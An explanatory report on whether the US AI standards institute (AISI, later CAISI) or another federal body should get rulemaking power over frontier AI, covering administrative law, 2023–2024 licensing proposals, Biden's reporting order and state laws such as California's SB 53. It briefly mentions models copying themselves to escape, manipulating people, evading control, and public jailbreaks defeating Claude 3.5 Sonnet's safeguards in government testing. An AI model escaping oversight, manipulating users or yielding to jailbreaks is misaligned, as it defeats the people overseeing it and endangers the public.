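# Rulemaking power for the US AI safety institute and federal regulation of frontier AI

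## How a US agency gets the power to make binding rules

Since 2023, the US Commerce Department has had a small institute for testing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The department first named it the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The institute also helps write guidance on how to measure and secure these models, but it cannot order a company to do anything. Members of Congress, AI developers and advocacy groups have argued since 2023 over whether the institute or some other federal body should have rulemaking authority, which is power given by Congress to issue regulations that have the force of law. People on the same side of that argument often have quite different powers in mind, and the differences come from administrative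 law much older than AI.

### Where the power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. In *Louisiana Public Service Comm'n v. FCC* (1986), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service and broadcasting, wanted state regulators to use its method of writing down the value of telephone equipment when they set local rates. The FCC's side argued that slower write-downs in the states would discourage investment in the national network. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the FCC because the statute withheld power over service within a state, and no policy reason could make up for that. "An agency may not confer power upon itself," the Court wrote. The Court also held that an agency can preempt, or displace, state law only while it acts within the authority that Congress delegated to it. CAISI has no such authority, so it cannot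 preempt a state's AI statute.

Congress usually leaves technical requirements to agencies instead of writing them all into statute, because agencies have the expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Critics object that voters cannot remove the officials who write the rules, and that those officials may stray from what Congress meant. Congress can limit the agency's discretion by writing a more precise statute, so every AI bill has to set how much the agency decides.

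A President alone cannot give an agency the power to make binding rules. An executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a delegation from Congress (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which still guides courts on this question, the Supreme Court held that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills by order. A 1957 House committee report said that most orders are directed at officials and affect private people only indirectly, a description that the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* treats as widely accepted.

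For example, Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the order puts no obligations on private parties and contains no penalty. To bind companies, a President needs a statute that authorizes the duty. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from model developers. Even then, a later President can end the duty by revoking the order.

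### Notice and comment, step by step

Agencies make most regulations by notice-and-comment rulemaking, the default procedure under section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). They rarely use the more trial-like "formal" procedure (Garvey 2017, *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*).

The agency drafts a proposal. On a difficult subject, it may first publish an advance notice asking the public for information. If the draft is "significant", most agencies must send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks it against the President's policies and circulates it to other agencies. If it is economically significant, the agency must also show that the benefits justify the costs. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, tracked 12 rules through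 OIRA review and found that 10 changed, about half of those in the regulatory text itself.

The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule, so an agency without rulemaking power from Congress would have to stop here. The public typically gets at least 30 days to comment. Officials must review the comments and may change the proposal. A significant rule goes back to OIRA before final publication. The agency publishes the final text with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and answers to the comments.

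A final rule ordinarily takes effect after a 30-day delay. For a major rule, generally one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, the delay is 60 days, according to GAO. Congress can use a fast-track procedure to overturn a rule by joint resolution. Opponents can also sue, and a court may vacate a rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. The Trump administration has added a "ten-for-one" requirement, under which agencies must identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. This would be difficult for a new regulator, which has no existing rules to repeal.

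Estimates of how long all this takes vary a good deal:

| Source | What it measured | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAO | average for 16 case-study rules, from initiation to final rule | about 4 years (range about 1 to nearly 14) |
| Public Citizen | average for economically significant rules, from first listing in the government's regulatory agenda | about 2.5 years; over 4 with an advance notice |
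| Cato Institute | median, from first notice in the agenda to final publication | 401 days |

The Public Citizen figures, from a consumer advocacy group, are cited in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The shortest figure is from *What Regulatory Ossification?*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The figures differ partly because some are medians and others are averages. A few very slow rules, like the six in Cato's data that took more than ten years, raise an average much more than a median. Cato also left out the time that litigation adds. GAO's 16 rules came from transport, environmental, food and drug, and securities regulators, and GAO warned that they do not represent all rules. None of these figures is for AI. The longer estimates are probably the safer guide for a first rule on a contested technology, from an office that has never written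 one. The White House review alone typically takes about two and a half months, according to *A note on rule reviews at OMB* from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group.

An agency may skip the full process and go straight to a final rule if it has good cause, meaning that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO found that agencies issued 55 major rules on COVID-19 by expedited procedures during the pandemic and claimed good cause for 41 of them. Military and foreign-affairs functions are exempt from notice and comment. Congress can also write a different procedure into the statute that grants the power, or require an agency to issue a particular rule.

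### Rules, orders, licences and guidance

A rule applies to everyone in a class. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards that every manufacturer selling cars in the US has to meet. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) calls this kind of rule a legislative rule, which an agency issues under delegated authority and which has the force of law.

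An order settles a particular matter. In March 2019, after two crashes abroad, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered American airlines to stop flying the Boeing 737 MAX. The order took effect the same day because the FAA did not have to write a new general standard for aircraft first. The FAA did need a statute that already let it act in an emergency.

A licence is permission a company must have before it starts. Nobody may run a broadcast station without one from the FCC, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943) lists what an applicant must supply: its citizenship, character, finances and technical qualifications, and the station's location, power, frequencies and hours. The APA classes a licensing decision as a kind of order, but people who argue about AI policy treat licensing separately because its effect on a company is different enough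 from that of other orders.

Guidance is not legally binding on anyone outside the government. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes guidance on how to design drug trials, but a drug maker can depart from it without breaking the law. The company may well follow it anyway, because the FDA will later decide whether to approve the drug. Guidance carries less weight when the agency that issues it has no such approval power. Agencies can issue and withdraw guidance much faster than binding rules because guidance doesn't require notice and comment.

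### NIST and the institute inside it

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress set up NIST in 1901 to look after measurement and technical standards. It keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks, and The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) credits it with setting American standards for data encryption, cellular networks and the internet. NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. Congress has given it research and standards work, but no general power to command private companies or fine them. Companies adopt its standards because customers and engineers trust them. A NIST standard becomes compulsory for a company when another authority requires it, for instance when a regulator copies it into a rule or a federal buyer puts it in a contract.

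The institute is in the same position. It has had its third name since Executive Order 14434, and was called CAISI from June 2025 until then. Its mandate, now on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, covers "voluntary standards" and "voluntary agreements" with developers, along with evaluations of American and foreign models. The institute must also guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. That duty is an odd fit for the regulator that some would like it to become.

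On paper, the head of CAISI answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Secretary of Commerce. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been acting head of CAISI since July 2026, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In practice, the reporting line is less clear. The Information reported in October 2026 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House connection was so far an informal reporting arrangement, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same story put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year.

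None of these moves gives the institute new legal power, and no statute prevented them. The executive branch created CAISI, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Congress has not codified its duties, meaning written them into statute. Codifying CAISI would make it harder for an administration to abolish or redirect, but would not by itself make it a regulator. If Congress wrote the current voluntary mandate into law unchanged, developers could still decline to cooperate.

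### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

Proposals for a federal AI body draw on six powers, and a single bill may combine several of them. The consequences for a developer that refuses to comply depend on the penalties Congress writes. So for the powers CAISI lacks, the consequences given here are the usual ones in other regulated industries.

1. **Voluntary testing.** This is what CAISI does now. A developer signs an agreement and hands over a model, sometimes before release and frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what it is capable of. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A developer that refuses, or that ignores the findings, breaks no law. If it has publicly promised to cooperate and then does not, it may face a claim for deceptive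 practices or, if its shares trade publicly, for misleading investors, as Arnold & Porter warn about voluntary commitments in general. A company that promised nothing runs no such risk.

2. **Compelled reporting.** The developer must give the government information, such as its frontier AI framework (its written plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks), the size of its training runs, or serious incidents. It does not have to change the model. The usual sanction for silence is a civil fine, and a knowingly false statement to a federal agency can already be a crime. The weakness is that officials depend on what the company itself has chosen to measure.

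3. **Compulsory testing.** The developer must let outsiders examine the model, either government staff or an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor that the government licenses. Refusal would bring a fine or, in a stricter version, a bar on release until the test is done. A duty to be tested is not a duty to pass. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make frontier companies have a licensed auditor but would not make them carry out its recommendations, Transformer reports.

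4. **Binding safety standards.** Here the developer has to reach a required level of safety, for example in how it protects a model from theft or what it does once tests reveal a dangerous capability. Car makers work under this kind of regime. They certify their own vehicles against NHTSA's standards and need no approval before they sell, but NHTSA can fine them and force a recall if the vehicles fall short. This is the power for which rulemaking authority matters most. Congress can put a simple duty to report or to submit to testing straight into a statute, while technical standards for a fast-changing product need someone to keep revising them.

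5. **Emergency orders.** The government tells one developer to suspend or restrict one model because it presents an imminent danger. The developer has to comply at once and usually contests the order afterwards. Defiance typically leads to a court injunction and mounting fines, and under some statutes to prosecution. The Commerce Department came close to this in 2026, when it used export controls to block Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, but it did so without any statute written for AI. An emergency order can be harsher on a company than any standard, though it reaches only the model it names.

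6. **Licensing.** The developer must apply for approval before it releases a model, or in some versions before it trains one, and must satisfy the agency that the model is safe enough. Under the other powers a model can normally go out unless officials find a reason to act, so delay and uncertainty work in the developer's favour; under licensing they work against it. To go ahead without a licence is itself an offence, even if the model harms nobody. The agency can also suspend or revoke a licence it has granted, which gives it a hold on the company after release.

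## 2023 and 2024: licensing proposals and an institute without rulemaking power

Licensing was the first of these powers that a leading AI company asked Congress to create. On 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that powerful models should need a licence. Congress never set up the agency he described. By the end of 2024, the federal government had a reporting requirement based on an executive order, and an institute that could test a model if the developer agreed.

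### Altman's proposal and the Senate's response

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the three witnesses what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing, gives Altman's answer. He wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licences to develop any model above a set level of capability. He would require models to pass safety tests for dangerous capabilities before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

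Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the law should draw the line. Altman said that the easiest threshold was compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, but that he would prefer one based on what the model can do. Off the cuff, he gave the examples of a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and one that can help create new biological agents. He said that a compute threshold would have to change over time, coming down as algorithms became more efficient. If a better algorithm halved the computation needed for a given model, a fixed threshold would miss a model that it would have caught a year earlier. A capability threshold avoids this problem. However, Altman had asked for licensing of both development and release, and a capability threshold is hard to use for a licence to train because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

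Several senators liked the idea. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and Altman agreed that an AI agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. Peter Welch, a Democrat, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with the technology and should set up a commission, as it had for the railroads and Wall Street. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not remember large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them.

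Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wanted a review like the one the FDA gives new drugs. A developer would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it to, say, 100 million people, and the agency could recall it later. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men. She wanted Congress to regulate particular high-risk uses of AI through existing regulators, and when Graham asked her whether there should be an agency for the technology itself, she said, "I don't think so." But she accepted Senator Chris Coons's point that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency as well.

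Other senators doubted that an agency would work. Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for a tool with so many uses. Altman replied that he wanted one for the much more powerful systems he expected later, not for the models of 2023. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that Congress could create ten agencies and company scientists would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientists of their own. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. He suggested letting people who were harmed sue the companies instead.

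Blumenthal told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's commentary *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. By May 2025, Altman's position had changed, and he was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). People still disagree about how much self-interest motivated his earlier request.

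### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law, a short outline without statutory text. The version from Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law alongside the body.

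The two senators' framework evidently took account of the objections from May. It called for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, to limit capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and industry. It also combined an agency with the lawsuits that Hawley had offered as an alternative to one. People harmed by an AI system could sue the company, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies.

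The framework gave no compute or capability threshold, no test for refusing a licence and no route of appeal. It also left open whether the oversight body could issue its own regulations or only apply conditions that Congress had written. The general idea had some outside support. The executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new body to license AI software. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but the two senators did not introduce a licensing bill in that Congress.

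### Executive Order 14110 and the reporting rule

President Biden moved faster, with the weaker tools available to a President. On 30 October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Developers had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report as well.

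The order based its threshold on the amount of computation used in training, the option Altman had called the easiest. Until Commerce worked out a better threshold, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the figure was 10^23. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the general threshold. Biden's order, which was aimed at the next generation of models, therefore did not require a report on GPT-4, although the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have required a license for it.

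The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to let the government steer industry towards military needs. One provision lets the President collect information from companies. Commerce has long used it for industrial base surveys, which are compulsory questionnaires on matters such as whether the country has enough suppliers of a military component. A company that wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible risks up to a year in prison. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun to use this power on AI developers.

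Commerce needed a regulation to make the duty permanent. In September 2024 its export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed one in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which would amend the existing survey regulations. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, explains that developers above the threshold would report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions. The reports would cover development work, red-team results and cybersecurity, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Proposes Reporting Requirement for AI Model Developers*. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a public comment from the technology think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected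 to using computing thresholds to decide who had to report.

This authority was limited even if every company accepted it. Commerce could ask what a developer had found, but it could not order the developer to run a particular test, fix a fault or hold a model back, so a company could report alarming red-team results and release the model the next day.

Some lawyers thought Biden's order exceeded the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, made this argument in a brief that cited the Act's definition of "national defense". The brief also argued that earlier administrations had used the Act to deal with tangible shortages and production crises, whereas the order used it to regulate a technology. Commerce could answer that its industry surveys had relied on the same provision for decades, and its proposed rule stayed close to that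 precedent by amending the survey regulations. But a survey usually describes an industry at one moment, while quarterly reports on a handful of companies look more like supervision. The order was revoked before any court ruled on the question.

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce had published its proposal 131 days earlier and had not issued a final rule. The shortest of the estimates for ordinary rulemaking, the Cato Institute's median of 401 days, is about three times that long. A final rule would only have given the government information, but it would have been harder to undo, since Commerce would normally have had to go through notice and comment again to repeal it.

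### AISI's founding and its agreements

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. She was in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. Commerce placed the institute inside NIST. The order had already asked NIST for guidance on testing dangerous models, and AISI took over much of that work. In July 2024 it published voluntary draft guidelines on how developers could keep people from misusing their models.

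For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute, while the British government had started its own with £100 million. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as director in February 2024. In April she added five people to the leadership, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback. More than 200 companies, universities and other organizations joined a consortium to help with the research. AISI therefore had some of the scientific expertise that Blumenthal had worried about, but little of the money.

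On 29 August 2024 NIST announced agreements between AISI and both OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, and work with it on research into measuring and reducing risks. AISI, working with UK AISI, also planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

The agreements were a gain for the government because they let officials run their own tests, whereas under the reporting rule officials would have read a company's account of its tests. But AISI could not demand access from a company that had not signed, and it announced no similar agreement with Google, Meta or xAI in 2024. It also could not insist on more time for testing or delay a launch.

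In their first joint test, AISI and UK AISI examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They tested its biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at software development, and its safeguards. AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's refusals, and in most cases the model gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models. They published their findings in November, about four weeks after the model's release. Anthropic had complied with its agreement, which did not make the release depend on the results. The two institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 and published that evaluation in December.

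Within the Commerce Department, therefore, the Bureau of Industry and Security could require developers to answer its questions but had no mandate to test their models. AISI, which had the staff to test models, could only request access to them. Congress would have had to pass a statute to combine these two roles and add a power to act on the results.

### What the statutes of 2024 would have done

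In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed something close to that. In *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), Senator King's office called it the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced models. It was much narrower than the Blumenthal-Hawley framework and left out elections, jobs, children and privacy. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, it would require only developers of the very largest and most advanced models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers.

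Under the framework, sellers of large amounts of computing power would report who was buying it. A developer would notify the government before training a model and would need a licence before releasing it. Licences would be tiered by risk, so a low-risk model could be released with open weights, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers. The senators left the choice of regulator open and asked for comments on whether it should be a new agency, an existing department or a body that coordinated several of them.

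By the time they introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act on 19 December 2024, they had decided on an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, which would have reviewed the most advanced models for the same four dangers before release. The title suggests that the sponsors were already trying to win over a Congress and a President more worried about China than about catastrophic accidents.

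The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, went further in a model bill published in April 2024. The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern. Developers would need a permit before training the systems of greatest concern. Most tools, such as fraud detectors and recommendation systems, would be exempt or could be cleared with a short form. Unlike the senators' frameworks, the model bill spelled out the administrative law. The agency could write and update binding rules on thresholds and safety standards, hold hearings and punish violations. In an emergency, its administrator could suspend permits, order work to stop and temporarily halt frontier development across the industry.

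In the same month, Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which instead aimed to encourage cooperation between government and AI companies, as GRIP's *Senate bill on AI seeks private sector participation in federal innovation* reported. The bill would have written AISI into law, given it research and testing duties, and kept its standards voluntary.

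| Proposal | Regulator | Before release | Binding rules | Status in January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework | left open | licence, in tiers | safeguards against four dangers | turned into a bill |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | new office in Commerce | government review | safeguards against four dangers | lapsed two weeks after introduction |
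| Center for AI Policy model bill | new agency | permit, needed before training | yes, plus emergency powers | never introduced |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | AISI, with no regulatory power | voluntary testing | none | through committee, no Senate vote |

### The case against licensing, and why nothing passed

Some of the best arguments against licensing came from two of its supporters, Altman and Marcus. At the 2023 hearing, when Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said that it might slow American companies enough for China to overtake them, and that a company like OpenAI could handle a regulatory burden that would stop a smaller one. Marcus added that an agency might only appear to be doing something while its paperwork kept small competitors out. Both still wanted an agency, and Altman proposed a high threshold that would leave startups and open-source projects under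 lighter rules. The 2024 frameworks took the same approach. It protects most small firms at first, but does less for a startup that grows towards the threshold. It also does less for a developer that wants to publish its model's weights, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

IBM's argument for regulating uses had more support in Congress, and it is a good one for many harms. An employer that uses a biased hiring tool already answers to a regulator for employment discrimination, so licensing the underlying model would add little. The argument is much weaker for the dangers in the Romney framework. Someone who asks a general-purpose model for help with a pathogen is not a regulated business that has deployed it for a high-risk use, so the natural place for a safeguard is the model itself. Hirono had made a similar point to Montgomery, saying that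 the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

A simpler objection was that licensing was premature. In 2023 there was no agreed test to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, and without one a licensing agency would have had wide discretion over who could do business. Supporters could answer that the agency would develop the tests, as AISI was starting to do. That answer is fair, but it is easier to accept for an agency that collects information than for one that can refuse licenses from its first day.

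These arguments do not fully explain why Congress passed nothing, because the voluntary bill also failed. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act in July 2024, and a House committee approved a similar bill in September. In October, more than 60 companies and organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to make the institute permanent by the end of the year. Neither the full Senate nor the full House voted on either bill.

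The licensing proposals failed to become law partly because of timing. They remained outlines for most of 2023 and 2024, and the one that became a Senate bill was introduced two weeks before the session ended, when all unpassed bills lapse. Congressional leaders also favoured other approaches. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and left regulation to the committees. In December, a bipartisan House task force recommended moving in small steps and relying on each sector's regulators, much as IBM had.

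The election made a compromise even less likely. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and after Trump won in November, Republicans had little reason to write one of its institutions into law before he took office. When the session ended on 3 January 2025, Congress had still not passed a statute to protect AISI from the new administration.

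## January 2025 to March 2026: a new name, a standards mission and the fight over state laws

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, AI developers no longer had to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. AISI and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place under the new administration. Over the next fourteen months the administration gave the institute a new mission but put much more effort into stopping states from regulating AI.

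### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which standards he meant, because AISI had published only voluntary ones.

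The U.S. Department of Commerce said AISI's 2024 strategic vision started from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Lutnick's statement dropped the first principle but kept much of the scientific work. CAISI would still evaluate models and help write guidelines. It would focus on "demonstrable risks", and Lutnick's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not mention the risk of people losing control of a model, although his list was not exhaustive. CAISI would also look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in foreign adversaries' AI systems, and serve as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research.

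Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The institute's later work partly supports both views. It kept testing American models for dangerous capabilities, but it also published a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American ones, which fits the new mission better than the old.

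In January 2026 the House held a hearing on the administration's AI policy, where two influential Republicans described what they wanted CAISI to be. Representative Jay Obernolte of California said he would soon introduce the Great American AI Act, which would write CAISI into law. He thought it unhealthy for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", the news site MeriTalk reported. He said CAISI's evaluations were essential to building "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". Under this approach, CAISI would work out how to test a model, and a regulator such as the FDA would decide what to require of a medical product that used the model.

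Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also supported codification, but he hardly mentioned testing. He wanted CAISI to focus on standards, "what NIST is really good at", because good standards would help many industries adopt AI. Neither he nor Obernolte proposed letting CAISI make rules. Under Obernolte's plan, a regulator could at least act on CAISI's findings, but the plan, like IBM's 2023 proposal, doesn't cover dangers that fall in no regulator's sector.

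### The moratorium and the 99-1 vote

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from filling the gap by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the President's large tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have held back state regulation without creating any federal rules for AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they test them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

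On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Fewer senators opposed preemption itself than voted for the removal. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise failed.

After the vote, supporters of preemption talked less about a pause and more about a national standard. When Trump presented his AI Action Plan later that month, he asked for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states", a line that the free-market R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* quotes with approval. This brought the argument over state laws much closer to the one over rulemaking power, because someone would have to write the rules for a national frontier AI standard, which a moratorium would not require. Congress still did not agree on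 a standard, and an attempt to limit state AI laws through the annual defence authorization act also failed in 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) noted.

### California, New York and Illinois

With the moratorium gone, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

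The law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, sorts companies into two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish, with each new model, a short report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing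 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

California requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes the company's voluntary commitments legally binding without a regulator having to write a standard. The state does not set the level of safety a framework must reach, and no official approves it. The weakness is that the company can change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

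Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is so narrow that a company would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody had yet come to harm.

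SB 53 gives state officials very little power to make rules. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend that the legislature change them. The Office of Emergency Services can issue regulations that let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal one is at least about as strict. The federal standard may be a guidance document, and a developer that opts to follow it but fails to comply violates California law. If CAISI published suitable guidance on incident reporting, California could therefore enforce it against developers that opted in, although CAISI could not.

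New York went further on this point. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's. They also gave the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad rulemaking and enforcement authority. When the law takes effect in January 2027, the department will have a power over frontier developers that no federal AI body has.

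Illinois had approved a third law, SB 315, by mid-2026. It makes developers bring in outside evaluators, a duty that lawmakers in both California and New York considered and then removed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the three laws:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
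| Who has duties | frontier developers | frontier developers | frontier developers and outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside evaluation | optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | compulsory |
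| Whistleblower protection | yes | no | yes |

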